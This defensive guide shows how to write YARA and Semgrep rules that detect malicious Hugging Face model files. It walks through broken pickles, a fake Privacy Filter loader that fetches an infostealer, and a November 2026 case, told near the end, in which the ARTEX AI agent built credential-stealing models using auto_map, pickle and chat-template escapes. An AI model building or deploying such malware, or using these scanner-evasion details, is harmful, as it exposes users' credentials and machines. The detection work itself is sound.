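YARA's speed is not a clear advantage, because the pickle is a small part of the archive in a current PyTorch file. A scanner that opens the archive reads perhaps a few hundred kilobytes, while YARA reads gigabytes of weights. YARA has the advantage when a team has thousands of rules to apply in a single pass.

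The rules also work on files other than pickles, which may be more useful in practice. `Python_Injects_Shellcode` works just as well on a loader script or a notebook. In the case Rapid7 investigated, two of the pickles downloaded shell scripts that were almost the same as the code inside a third pickle, `wsc.pth`. One YARA pattern for that shared code would match `wsc.pth` and both scripts, while Picklescan can't scan shell scripts.

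## Damaged and repacked model files: the nullifAI models of 2025

In January 2025 ReversingLabs, a software security company, reported two Hugging Face repositories with malicious PyTorch files that the platform's scanner had not flagged as unsafe. The payload was a typical reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's server and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* mislabeled it a web shell, which is a script planted on a web server. A YARA rule written for one would probably miss the other.

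The pickles were in 7z archives instead of the ZIP archives PyTorch uses, and each pickle broke with an error shortly after the payload. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI. The 7z packing made the files less dangerous, because `torch.load` can't open a 7z archive and a victim would have had to unpack it first. Neither repository imitated a well-known model, and ReversingLabs thought both looked more like a test of a new method than an attack. But the 7z packing and the broken pickles each exposed a gap in Picklescan, and the two gaps have opposite consequences for YARA.

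### A pickle that breaks after the payload

Python runs pickle instructions as it reads them, without first checking the rest of the file. If an early instruction opens a shell and a later one is invalid, the shell is already open when the error appears. Picklescan, by contrast, first checked that the whole pickle was valid, and looked for dangerous functions only if it was.

ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle that writes a short text file. Picklescan flagged the intact version. The researchers then damaged the pickle by one byte near the end. Picklescan reported an error and no dangerous function, but Python still wrote the text file before failing.

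Picklescan uses different exit codes for failed scans and clean results, but a pipeline that blocks files only when the exit code indicates malware would have let the damaged pickle through.

ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken pickles. Version 0.0.20 added support for 7z archives, according to the release notes in Safety CLI's *Picklescan*. Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities* dates that version to February 12.

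A broken stream doesn't affect most YARA rules. `Pickle_Imports_Exec_Or_Eval`, the rule from the previous section, looks for a sequence of bytes without parsing the pickle, so it gives the same result for intact and damaged files. Damage can affect rules that also test the file's structure, such as HiddenLayer's `MaliciousPickle`, which requires STOP as the last byte. The damaged test file still ended in STOP, but the rule would miss a pickle that was cut short before it. Rule writers add such tests to reduce false positives, but a test on the end of a pickle depends on bytes that Python may never reach.

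A YARA rule can also produce the opposite error by matching a dangerous import that comes after the break, where Python won't run it. This is strictly a false positive, but a weight file with a broken pickle and an unused call to `exec` is still worth inspecting.

### What compression does to a rule

A compressed container is much harder to scan. Compression replaces repeated sequences with short references and re-encodes the rest, so words such as `builtins` and `exec` usually disappear from the bytes on disk. The `base64` and `xor` modifiers don't help, because a compressed word has no fixed form to search for. In a compressed 7z archive, YARA can reliably find little more than the signature at the start, `37 7A BC AF 27 1C`.

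PyTorch's own archives are easier to scan. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), `torch.save` has by default written an uncompressed ZIP64 archive, a variant of ZIP for very large files, since version 1.6.0. The pickle, `data.pkl`, comes first, followed by a note of the byte order, the weights as separate members, and a version number. PyTorch pads the headers so that each member starts at a multiple of 64 bytes. Because the archive is uncompressed, the pickle is one unbroken run of bytes near the start of the file, and the patterns from the previous section match it without unpacking the archive.

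A rule can check whether this is the case. Every ZIP member has a header with its compression method in the two bytes at position 8, where zero means no compression. For the first member, the test is:

```
uint32(0) == 0x04034B50 and uint16(8) != 0   // ZIP, first member compressed
```

`torch.save` doesn't produce such files, so a match on a `.pt` file suggests that somebody repacked it, perhaps only to save space. Whatever the reason, a clean result from the other rules is no evidence that the archive's first member is safe. The test checks only that member, so it can miss compressed members later in the archive.

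Unpacking helps even when patterns can match in place. It separates the pickle from gigabytes of weights, which removes most chance matches. Position tests such as `at 0` work again because the pickle starts at the beginning of its own file. Rule sets with a size limit also become usable, even one that contains the global rule from YARA's manual, `filesize < 2MB`, which stops every other rule from matching larger files.

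### The containers a scanner has to recognise

Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* warns that "PyTorch file" can mean several different formats. Fickling distinguishes eight, which the table groups into six rows. TorchScript is PyTorch's format for models that can run without Python, and TorchServe is a server for PyTorch models.

| Format | Contents | Does `torch.load` read it? | Can a pattern match without unpacking? |
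|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 0.1.1 | TAR with `sys_info`, `pickle`, `storages` and `tensors` | Yes | Yes |
| PyTorch 0.1.10 | Several pickles in a row, then raw weights | Yes | Yes |
| PyTorch 1.3 (the usual format today) | ZIP with `data.pkl` | Yes | If the member is uncompressed |
| TorchScript 1.0 and 1.1 | ZIP with `model.json`; 1.1 adds `attributes.pkl` | No | If the member is uncompressed |
| TorchScript 1.3 and 1.4 | ZIP with `data.pkl` and `constants.pkl`; 1.4 adds a version number | Only 1.4 | If the member is uncompressed |
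| PyTorch model archive (`.mar`) | ZIP with Python code and pickles | No, but TorchServe does | If the member is uncompressed |

The formats that `torch.load` doesn't read still belong in the list, because other programs may open them.

TorchScript archives also cause false positives. According to Debian's *serialization.md*, a copy of PyTorch's notes on the format, they store the model's methods and classes as readable `.py` files in a folder called `code/`. A rule that flags any Python source inside a weight file will match all of them.

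Other frameworks use other containers. *DITTO*, a study of pickle scanning (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes pickles inside ZIP, gzip and TAR files. NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for speech and language models, packs its checkpoints as TAR archives. TAR doesn't compress its contents, so patterns match inside a plain `.tar` file but not inside a `.tar.gz`, which is compressed.

### Unpacking before the scan

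A scanning program can handle all of these with one recursive procedure:

```
scan(file, depth):
    run the YARA rules on the file itself
    for each container format that fits the file's content:
        if the depth or size limit is reached:
            mark the result "incomplete" and stop unpacking
        for each member, whatever its name:
            scan(member, depth + 1)
        if the container cannot be read to the end:
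            mark the result "incomplete"
            keep everything found so far
```

The procedure identifies formats by content because file extensions are unreliable. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded the same malicious pickle to Hugging Face under several names. Picklescan flagged it when the name ended in `.h5`, `.onnx`, `.pkl` or `.pt`, but reported "not a pickle" when the name ended in `.json`, `.skops` or `.keras`. Qin and colleagues collected 10,125 files from popular repositories, all with extensions that suggest pickle, but 580 of them did not need it.

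PyTorch doesn't rely on the extension either. Its loader treats a file as a ZIP archive if the first four bytes are `50 4B 03 04`. According to a comment in the source code, Python's own ZIP test is looser and can accept a file with the signature elsewhere. Two programs can therefore identify the same file as different formats. Trail of Bits used such differences to build polyglots, which are files valid in more than one format, and warns that such a file could be a harmless model in one program and a backdoored one in another. For this reason, the procedure tries every format that fits instead of stopping at the first.

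The limits protect the scanner from archives that expand to an enormous size or are nested many levels deep. A depth limit of five is enough for ordinary models, since even a PyTorch file inside a `.tar.gz` has only three container layers. The expansion ratio is a better measure than a fixed size limit, which is hard to choose because legitimate weight files can be hundreds of gigabytes. Trained weights barely compress, so an archive that grows more than tenfold probably contains something else, though an array of zeros can also expand this much. The unpacker should run in an isolated process and choose its own names for extracted files, because a malicious archive can contain a path that leads outside the target folder.

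The scan has to include both the container and its members. Only a scan of the whole file covers bytes that belong to no member, such as data before or after a ZIP archive. The members need their own scan because they may be compressed. The scanner shouldn't choose members by extension, as Picklescan did inside PyTorch archives until a fix in early 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-1889* (2025) records that Picklescan could miss a second pickle with an unusual extension that `torch.load` would still load.

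An alternative is to let the machine learning framework find the pickles. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, calls the model's normal loading function and intercepts each pickle just before Python would run it. It then traces the pickle's instructions without executing the dangerous ones. Because the framework does the unpacking, DITTO checks the same pickles that a real load would use and doesn't need its own copy of every format's rules. It read all 1,051 models in the researchers' benchmark. But somebody has to know which loading function the model needs, and the framework's own unpacking code runs on a hostile file. Interception could also supply extracted pickles to YARA, although Qin and colleagues did not try this.

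### Files that fail to parse

Picklescan's later vulnerabilities resemble the one ReversingLabs found in that the scanner was stricter than the loader. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10156* (2025) describes a version that stopped at a bad checksum in a ZIP archive and returned no results, although PyTorch might load the same file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) describes an error caused by a plain pickle with a PyTorch extension. The scanner expected an archive and didn't try reading the file as a pickle.

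A scanner should therefore continue past an error where it can, try the other formats, and record the problem. It can't treat every error as proof of an attack. PyTorch has a setting that skips the checksums when saving, and its documentation warns that ordinary unzipping tools may reject the resulting file. An interrupted download also produces a broken archive, and a scanner can't read a password-protected archive without the password.

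Qin and colleagues' results are mixed on how suspicious a failed scan is. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 1,266 of the 10,125 files. Of these, 685 used pickle, and the researchers found nothing malicious in any of them. In their benchmark, however, Fickling failed to read only 12 models, and by the study's counts nine of these were attacks. Researchers had built those nine to expose weaknesses in scanners, so the proportion would be far lower among ordinary downloads, but attackers also have reason to build such files and are able to do so.

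A repository should hold back a file its scanner can't fully read, without calling it malware. A second tool, then a person, can try to read it, and nobody should load it in the meantime. PyPI's *Standalone pickle security scanner extracted from ModelAudit* describes a tool that gives the verdict "clean" only if the scan was complete and found nothing. Otherwise the scan's status can be "inconclusive" or "error", with notes on any limit it reached or any part it skipped. A YARA pipeline needs the same distinction because YARA reports only matches, so an empty result could mean a harmless model or an archive it couldn't search.

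### A rule for mismatched file types

A 7z archive with a PyTorch name is easy to detect without unpacking. YARA doesn't normally make a file's name available to rules, so the rule below takes it from an external variable, `filename`:

```
rule PyTorch_Name_Other_Content : triage
{
    meta:
        description = "Named like PyTorch weights, but another file type"
    strings:
        $ustar = "ustar"
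    condition:
        filename matches /\.(pt|pth|ckpt|bin)$/i and
        not (
            uint32(0) == 0x04034B50 or    // ZIP: current PyTorch
            uint8(0) == 0x80 or           // pickle: older PyTorch
            $ustar at 257                 // TAR: oldest PyTorch
        )
}
```

In the original YARA, the option `-d filename=model.pt` sets the variable on the command line. VirusTotal's *External global variables* explains that YARA-X needs the variable defined when it compiles the rules, so a pipeline can compile them with an empty name and set the real one before each scan. Some products set the variable automatically, and LimaCharlie's *YARA Modules & External Variables* lists `filename` and `extension` among the values that its endpoint sensor fills in. A rule doesn't compile if the variable is undefined, which is why users on GitHub have reported "undefined identifier"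 errors from public rules.

The rule will match many harmless files, mostly because many different formats use the `.bin` extension. Prem AI's *Model Formats* shows a model named `ggml-model.bin` in GGML, a predecessor of GGUF. The fastText library and Intel's OpenVINO also use `.bin` for formats unrelated to PyTorch. The rule also often matches files in repositories cloned without Git's large-file extension, which have a short text stub in place of each weight file. Very old pickles without a PROTO instruction match as well. Teams that get too many false positives can drop `bin` from the list, or replace the whole `not (...)` block with `uint32(0) == 0xAFBC7A37`, which matches only 7z archives and would miss other unusual containers.

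The opposite mismatch, a pickle with a harmless-looking name, needs a separate condition. For JSON files, `filename endswith ".json" and uint8(0) == 0x80` is enough, because valid JSON text never starts with that byte. The same test can flag valid safetensors files, because they begin with the header length, stored lowest byte first, and that byte can be `0x80`.

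## A malicious loader script: the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter repository of May 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. On May 7 HiddenLayer found an imitation, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. The malicious code was in an ordinary Python script, and the attack worked by persuading people to run it (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

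### From the model card to the infostealer

The attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. They changed the instructions to tell users to clone the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `python loader.py` on Linux and macOS. According to The Hacker News (2026), the stated purpose was to install dependencies and start the model.

`loader.py` begins with decoy code, a class called `DummyModel` that prints fake training output for a made-up dataset. It then calls a function with the reassuring name `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, which does the following:

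1. It turns off certificate checks for web connections.
2. It decodes a Base64-encoded address on JSON Keeper, a public site for sharing snippets of JSON.
3. It downloads the document at that address and reads the field `cmd`.
4. It passes the contents of that field to PowerShell, the Windows command shell, with the window hidden.
5. It suppresses any error.

On Linux and macOS, the PowerShell call failed silently, so the user saw only the fake training. On Windows, the command downloaded a batch file, `update.bat`, from api.eth-fastscan[.]org. The batch file requested administrator rights, excluded certain paths from Microsoft Defender's scans, and downloaded a 1.07-megabyte program, which it ran through a scheduled task whose name imitated Microsoft Edge's updater. The program was an infostealer, malware that collects credentials and sends them to the attacker. It took browser passwords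 and cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots.

The repository reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The download count is therefore a poor guide to the number of victims.

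Some of the same accounts followed a user called `anthfu`, who had uploaded six repositories with a similar `loader.py` on April 24. Five of the six had "GGUF" in their names. GGUF is a safer weight format, but it doesn't protect a user who runs a script from the same repository.

Scanners built for weight files are little help here. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, Picklescan and ModelScan on their collection of repositories with custom code, and the scanners flagged nothing in the code that runs at load. The researchers' method traces code from the files that a library imports automatically, so it would probably have skipped this `loader.py` too, because the user runs it by hand.

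### Why one text has three Base64 forms

`loader.py` contains the JSON Keeper address only in Base64, so a search for the plain text would miss it. Base64 splits each group of three bytes (24 bits) into four six-bit characters. The same word can therefore be encoded in three ways, depending on whether it starts at the first, second or third byte of a group. The table shows all three for `jsonkeeper`, with the letter X standing for any preceding character and the padding left off.

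| Text | In Base64 | Part that depends only on `jsonkeeper` |
|---|---|---|
| `jsonkeeper` | `anNvbmtlZXBlcg` | `anNvbmtlZXBlc` |
| `Xjsonkeeper` | `WGpzb25rZWVwZXI` | `pzb25rZWVwZX` |
| `XXjsonkeeper` | `WFhqc29ua2VlcGVy` | `qc29ua2VlcGVy` |

The right-hand column leaves out characters at the edges that mix bits from `jsonkeeper` with bits from the surrounding text. In the malicious address, the name follows `https://`, which has eight characters. Eight leaves a remainder of two when divided by three, so the encoded address contains `qc29ua2VlcGVy`. If the name followed `http://`, which has seven characters, the encoded address would contain `pzb25rZWVwZX`. An analyst who encoded `jsonkeeper` on its own and searched for the result would find neither string.

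YARA's `base64` modifier, new in version 4.0.0 (Stevens, 2020, *YARA v4.0.0*), generates all three forms. The YARA-X source code on Docs.rs derives them by the same method as the table. The original engine cuts more from the edges, so its pattern for "This program cannot" also matches "Dhis program cannow", as VirusTotal warns. This happens because one of the three forms lacks the two characters that hold most of the first and last letters, as shown by output in *Base64 modifier in YARA* (wxsBSD, 2019).

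The `base64` modifier accepts only plain text patterns, which in YARA-X must be at least three bytes long, and it can't be combined with `nocase`, `xor` or `fullword`. It matches only the encoded text, so the unencoded text needs its own pattern. PowerShell's encoded commands use two bytes per character before Base64 encoding, so a rule for them needs `wide base64`.

### An indicator rule

```
rule Fake_Privacy_Filter_Paste : indicator
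{
    meta:
        description = "Refers to the paste page used in the May 2026 attack"
    strings:
        $plain   = "com/b/AVNNE"
        $encoded = "com/b/AVNNE" base64
    condition:
        any of them
}
```

The patterns start at `com` so that the rule doesn't contain the complete hostile address, which could set off link scanners when analysts share the rule. Eleven characters are still enough to make a chance match in ordinary text very unlikely. The rule also matches security reports about the attack, even those that put brackets around the dot in the address, because the brackets come before `com`.

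The rule matches `loader.py` but stops working once the attackers change the paste address in the script. They had little reason to change it, because they could edit the command on the paste page without touching the repository. This made the address a more durable indicator than most.

### A family rule

A family rule describes code that one group of attackers reuses. HiddenLayer names three details of `loader.py` that would survive a change of address:

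```
rule Fake_Privacy_Filter_Loader : family
{
    strings:
        $function = "_verify_checksum_integrity"
        $decoy    = "class DummyModel"
        $no_window = /creationflags\s{0,4}=\s{0,4}(0x0?8000000|134217728|subprocess\.CREATE_NO_WINDOW)/
    condition:
        filesize < 1MB and 2 of them
}
```

The regular expression matches the Windows setting that starts a program without a visible window, whether the setting is written as a hexadecimal number, a decimal number or a name. A size limit makes sense because the rule is for scripts.

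None of the patterns is good evidence alone. Programmers often call a class `DummyModel` in tests, ordinary Windows tools hide console windows, and a legitimate downloader could have a function that verifies checksums. But a file with two of them is unusual enough for a person to review. Because the rule requires only two, it still matches if the attackers rename either the function or the class, but not if they rename both.

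More patterns would make the rule harder to evade. *Introducing GuardDog 2.0* (2024), by Datadog Security Labs, includes a rule for a JavaScript campaign that stole cryptocurrency. The rule lists 13 function names and matches any file that contains at least five, so it would still match if the attackers renamed eight of them. It also matches files that combine cryptocurrency functions with references to a particular wallet.

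### A behaviour rule

The next rule matches Python files that can download something, decode something and start a process. It doesn't use the attackers' names or addresses. Like the rule for mismatched file types, it uses the external variable `filename`.

```
rule Python_Fetch_Decode_Run : behaviour
{
    strings:
        $fetch1  = /(import|from)\s{1,4}requests/
        $fetch2  = "urllib.request"
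        $fetch3  = "urlopen"
        $decode1 = "b64decode"
        $decode2 = "fromhex"
        $run1    = "subprocess" fullword
        $run2    = "os.system"
        $run3    = "os.popen"
    condition:
        filename matches /\.(py|ipynb)$/i and
        any of ($fetch*) and any of ($decode*) and any of ($run*)
}
```

The pattern for `subprocess` is the bare module name because Python code can call the same function in several ways. A script can call `subprocess.run(...)`, or it can import `run` first and then call `run(...)`, which a pattern for `subprocess.run` would miss. However, the rule also matches the word in a comment.

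`loader.py` should match the rule if it downloads with `requests` or `urllib`, the two usual choices. Some legitimate loaders will match too. A model's setup code might download weights, decode a vocabulary stored in Base64 and start a compiler to build GPU code, and it is normal to find all three in one file.

The malicious loader differs from such code mainly in its efforts to hide. A second rule can build on the first and require a sign of concealment in the same file:

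```
rule Python_Fetch_Decode_Run_Hidden : behaviour
{
    strings:
        $window  = /-WindowStyle["',\\ ]{1,8}Hidden/ nocase
        $flag    = "CREATE_NO_WINDOW"
        $flag_n  = "0x08000000"
        $no_cert = /verify\s{0,4}=\s{0,4}False|_create_unverified_context|CERT_NONE/
        $url     = "https://" base64
    condition:
        Python_Fetch_Decode_Run and any of them
}
```

The first pattern allows quotation marks and commas between `-WindowStyle` and `Hidden` because Python programs usually pass a command as a list of separate strings. HiddenLayer's report prints the PowerShell command as one line, so a pattern copied from it would miss source code written that way. The last pattern finds any web address encoded in Base64. Legitimate loaders rarely need to encode the address they download from, but they may turn off certificate checks to get through a company's proxy, so this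 stricter rule will still produce some false positives.

Trail of Bits' *YARA-X Rule Authoring* advises testing every rule on known harmless files before deployment. For these rules, model code would be a better test than the Windows system files that malware analysts normally use, since few of those contain Python. Siddiq and colleagues retrieved 128,487 Python files from model repositories, and 67,009 of those could run during loading.

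### Which checks link the two loaders

The `loader.py` in the six earlier repositories has a different SHA-256 hash from the one in `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, but HiddenLayer found that both contain the same paste address and have "nearly identical functionality". The table compares the checks on both files and on two hypothetical later versions.

| Check | `Open-OSS` loader | Six earlier copies | New paste address | New address and new names |
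|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the `Open-OSS` loader | Match | No match | No match | No match |
| Indicator rule | Match | Match | No match | No match |
| Family rule | Match | Probably | Match | No match |
| Behaviour rule | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely |

A hash of the earlier loader would have linked the six `anthfu` repositories to each other but not to the fake Privacy Filter, whereas the indicator rule links all seven. An analyst who examined one of the `anthfu` loaders in late April could have written the indicator rule, and it would have matched the new repository on upload. The family rule probably links all seven too, but HiddenLayer doesn't list the function and class names in the earlier file, which are needed to confirm this.

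The behaviour rule is the hardest to evade, but it would match many unrelated loaders as well as all seven repositories, so a match gives no reason to think that two files have the same author. Incident responders need the indicator and family rules to find the rest of a campaign. The behaviour rule is more useful for screening new models.

### Batch files and notebooks

HiddenLayer gives the hash of `start.bat` but doesn't describe its contents. Its description of `update.bat` is detailed enough for a rule:

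```
rule Script_Elevates_And_Excludes : behaviour
{
    strings:
        $exclude = "-ExclusionPath" nocase
        $elevate = /-Verb["', ]{1,6}RunAs/ nocase
        $task    = /schtasks[^\r\n]{1,300}highest/ nocase
        $fetch   = /DownloadFile|Invoke-WebRequest|\bcurl\b/ nocase
    condition:
        filesize < 1MB and $exclude and 1 of ($elevate, $task, $fetch)
}
```

The patterns use `nocase` because batch files and PowerShell ignore case. A legitimate installer may ask for administrator rights or download a file, so the rule requires the Defender exclusion, which a model hardly ever needs. In this attack, `update.bat` was never in the repository, so the rule could have found it only on a victim's disk. A repository scan would catch the same steps if another attacker put them in `start.bat`.

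Notebooks need more care because an `.ipynb` file is JSON and stores each cell as a list of strings, usually one per line of code. JSON adds backslashes, and a statement that runs over two lines is split by quotes, a comma and spaces. `Python_Fetch_Decode_Run` still works because its patterns are short and contain no quotation marks. Notebooks can also contain saved output, including Base64 images, where very short patterns can match by chance.

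A notebook can run shell commands too, on lines that start with an exclamation mark. This pattern finds one that downloads a script and runs it immediately:

```
$pipe = /"\s{0,8}!\s{0,4}(curl|wget)[^"\r\n]{1,300}\|\s{0,4}(sudo\s{1,4})?(ba)?sh\b/
```

It matches malicious notebooks, but also the standard command for installing Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Many tutorials include that command. A team could exclude the addresses of installers it trusts. Extracting the code first avoids most of the formatting problems. In January 2023, Semgrep, a code scanner that parses source code, added an option to join JSON string lists into Python code, according to the changelog on OCaml's website.

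### What the repository doesn't contain

No YARA rule run on the repository's files can identify the infostealer, because the repository never contained it. `loader.py` contains the address of a paste page, which held a command that led to another server. The domain api.eth-fastscan[.]org first appeared in this chain on the paste page, so a rule matching that domain would have missed the repository.

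The attackers could therefore change the attack at any time without changing any file that Hugging Face had scanned. HiddenLayer saw several slightly different versions of `update.bat`. The domain also served a different program, which contacted a server known from an attack through npm, the package registry for JavaScript. The Hacker News identifies the malware in that attack as ValleyRAT, a remote-control program. An attacker could also leave the paste page empty until a repository becomes popular. A scanner that follows the address would then find nothing, and could detect the loader only by its ability to fetch and run a command.

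YARA rules could easily detect the infostealer itself, because its readable strings include source file names such as `src/anti_vm/debug.rs` and status messages about disabling Windows event logging. These rules belong on users' machines, where the program arrives, and they wouldn't have prevented the download. Restricting network access while a model loads would have been more useful.

A script can also hide its strings by assembling them while it runs. If a module's name is stored only as two halves that the program joins, YARA can't find the whole name in the file. This defeats patterns for function names as well as addresses. A rule can look for signs of the assembly, such as long lists of character numbers, but legitimate model code routinely handles text as numbers too.

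### Tools that parse Python

Semgrep matches the structure of a program instead of its bytes, so it can distinguish a comment from a function call and recognise an imported function under another name. It also tracks constant values. For example, Semgrep's PyPI page shows a search for the number 2 finding `x = 1; y = x + 1`. Semgrep's *Constant propagation* describes how the tool replaces a variable with its known value wherever the program uses it later. This can undo simple string assembly, but it doesn't help when the value comes from a server. Semgrep also stops tracking a variable that other code might have changed. In Semgrep's Java example, it tracks a private text field but not the same field when it is public.

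For `loader.py`, Semgrep's greatest advantage is that it can test whether the downloaded text reaches the new process:

```
rules:
  - id: downloaded-text-starts-process
    mode: taint
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Text from the network is passed to a new process
    pattern-sources:
      - pattern: requests.get(...)
      - pattern: urllib.request.urlopen(...)
    pattern-sinks:
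      - pattern: subprocess.$FUNCTION(...)
```

The three dots stand for any arguments, and `$FUNCTION` stands for any function in the module. This rule should match the malicious loader, because one function downloads the command and passes it to PowerShell. It should not match the legitimate loader that downloads weights and then starts a compiler, because the compiler's command contains nothing the loader downloaded. `Python_Fetch_Decode_Run` does not distinguish between the two. However, the free Community Edition of Semgrep analyses one file at a time, so an attacker can evade the rule by putting the download and the process call in separate modules.

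*Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared existing YARA and Semgrep rules on malicious Python packages from PyPI, Python's public package registry. The YARA rules had a precision of 35.0%, meaning that about a third of their alarms were correct, and a recall of 23.4%, the share of malicious packages they found. The Semgrep rules had a precision of 70.9% and a recall of 32.0%. Only 46 of the 4,574 YARA rules concerned open-source packages, against 334 of the 2,841 Semgrep rules, so the comparison mostly reflects what people had written rules for rather than any advantage Semgrep gains from parsing code.

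The researchers then had a language model write 452 YARA and 311 Semgrep rules for such packages. Together, the rules had a precision of 85.2% and a recall of 91.8% on a test set of 1,633 malicious and 500 legitimate packages. They must therefore have flagged roughly 260 of the legitimate packages, more than half, which would make them unusable for automatic blocking. The figures for the existing YARA rules are also doubtful, since they imply about 700 false alarms from 500 legitimate packages. In a separate, more convincing test, Zhang and colleagues generated YARA rules from two packages in each group of similar malware, and these rules detected 90% of the rest. This supports using rules written for malware families, at least against attackers who reuse their code as heavily as the ones behind the two loaders did.

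### How GuardDog moved from Semgrep to YARA

GuardDog, an open-source scanner for malicious packages from the monitoring company Datadog, started with the Semgrep engine and added YARA in August 2024. OpenSSF's *GuardDog* says that at that stage Semgrep looked for behaviour that depends on the programming language, such as sending environment variables to a server, while YARA looked for patterns such as Base64 strings.

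The YARA example that Datadog published with that version is a simplified rule for suspicious links, and its regular expressions end in `$`. In many search tools, `$` means the end of a line, but in YARA it means the end of the file. As printed, the rule can find a suspicious link only if the link is the last thing in the file.

GuardDog 3.0 dropped Semgrep in June 2026. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) explains that Semgrep used a lot of memory on large files and started a new process for every scan. Datadog's Semgrep rules had also come to fit known samples so closely that they missed new malware. Because that problem came from the rules, it could easily return in YARA.

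To make up for YARA's lack of context, GuardDog uses two kinds of rule and combines their matches in a program outside YARA. Capability rules detect what code can do, such as open a network connection. Threat rules detect suspicious details, such as an unusual domain or a routine that decodes hidden text. According to GuardDog's documentation for version 3.2.0 (August 2026), a capability and a threat in the same file form a risk, and a pair split across two files forms a lower-severity one. `Python_Fetch_Decode_Run_Hidden` works on the same principle, but only within one file.

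GuardDog then gives the package a score from 0 to 10. The severity of the worst finding and how specific the matches are to malware count for 30% each. The completeness of the attack, from first access to sending out data, and the sophistication of its techniques count for 20% each. A loader that downloads the rest of the attack from a remote server may lose points for completeness, because the code that steals data isn't in the files.

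GuardDog can scan a local folder, so a team could run it on a cloned model repository. But it was built for software packages, and by default its YARA scan skips files ending in `.json`, `.md`, `.txt` and `.yaml`, among others. That setting avoids many false positives in documentation and test data, but in a model repository it also skips `config.json`, which can specify the Python code a loader imports.

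## Configuration files that point to attacker code: the llama-3.2-1b-tuned repository of November 2026

Users had to start the fake Privacy Filter's script by hand. A configuration file can remove that step, because `config.json` can name Python files in the repository for the loading library to import. On November 24, 2026, JFrog described such an attack in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. An AI agent had uploaded `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, a repository that looked like a small language model but stole credentials from machines that loaded it.

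### How auto_map works

The `transformers` library contains code for several hundred model architectures, and `config.json` usually only has to name one of them. If the library lacks the architecture, the publisher adds Python files to the repository and lists them in a field called `auto_map`:

```
{
  "model_type": "example",
  "auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_example.ExampleConfig",
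    "AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_example.ExampleForCausalLM"
  }
}
```

The names on the left are generic classes in `transformers`. `AutoConfig` reads a model's settings, and `AutoModelForCausalLM` loads a model that generates text. Each value on the right gives a file, without its `.py` extension, and a class in that file. If a value starts with the name of another repository and two hyphens, the library fetches the file from that repository. Tokenizers, which split text into the units a model reads, can have their own `auto_map` in `tokenizer_config.json`.

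When a user loads such a model with `trust_remote_code=True`, the library takes these steps:

1. It downloads `config.json` and finds `auto_map`.
2. It checks that the user has set the flag.
3. It downloads the configuration module and imports it.
4. It does the same with the model's module.
5. It looks for the weights.

A payload in the configuration module therefore runs at step 3. Neither safetensors weights nor PyTorch's `weights_only` setting prevents this, because both matter only at step 5. If the weights are missing, the resulting error occurs after the payload has run, as it did with the broken nullifAI pickles.

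With the flag off, the library uses its own class for that model type if it has one. Otherwise, it stops and prompts the user to allow the code. `transformers` has included the Llama and Mistral architectures for years, so users seldom have a technical reason to set the flag for a fine-tuned version of either.

### The agent's two models

The agent was part of ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing system released in July 2026. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, describes ARTEX as an orchestration layer that directs several agents and works with any language model its operator connects. In this case the model was GPT-5.4, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a summary of JFrog's findings.

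`llama-3.2-1b-tuned` had three routes to execution:

| Route | Location of the code | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Custom classes | Python modules named in `config.json` | Leaving `trust_remote_code` off |
| Pickle | Two `.bin` files, one in PyTorch's older format | PyTorch 2.6 or later with its default `weights_only=True` |
| Chat template | Jinja code that tries to escape the template sandbox | The sandbox in `transformers`, but not a server that uses plain Jinja |

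The payload collected the environment variables of its own process and of the container's first process. These variables often contain a server's passwords and API keys. The payload also took the service-account token that Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, gives to the programs it manages. It then encoded the results in Base64 and committed them as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using a write token stored in the payload.

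Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the payload on the machine it was running on, making that machine the first victim. The payload sent the machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including an OpenAI key, database credentials and the agent's task list. JFrog used this data to attribute the campaign to ARTEX with high confidence. The task data also showed that the same operation ran a phishing server. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

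The account next uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader behaved. Five hours after the first model, it published `mistral-7b-utterance` under a new account name. This repository had no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its payload searched for a folder called `/scratch/models` and for the settings of particular databases and messaging software, which suggests that the operator was targeting one model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim.

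### Markers that last five hours

JFrog published two YARA rules with its report, and ThreatRoundup recommends running them over the local Hugging Face cache and any disks that hold models. The marker strings that ThreatRoundup lists are also enough for a simple indicator rule:

```
rule Llama_Tuned_Markers : indicator
{
    meta:
        description = "Strings from the November 2026 ARTEX model campaign"
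    strings:
        $marker  = "RCE43861"
        $test    = "EXECUTED_NOEXFIL"
        $org     = "probeorg9x7y2"
        $account = "hfusr5488184"
    condition:
        any of them
}
```

`$marker` also matches the longer form `RCE43861-modeling`. The payload identified itself to web servers as `rce`, but a string that short would match too much ordinary text to be useful here.

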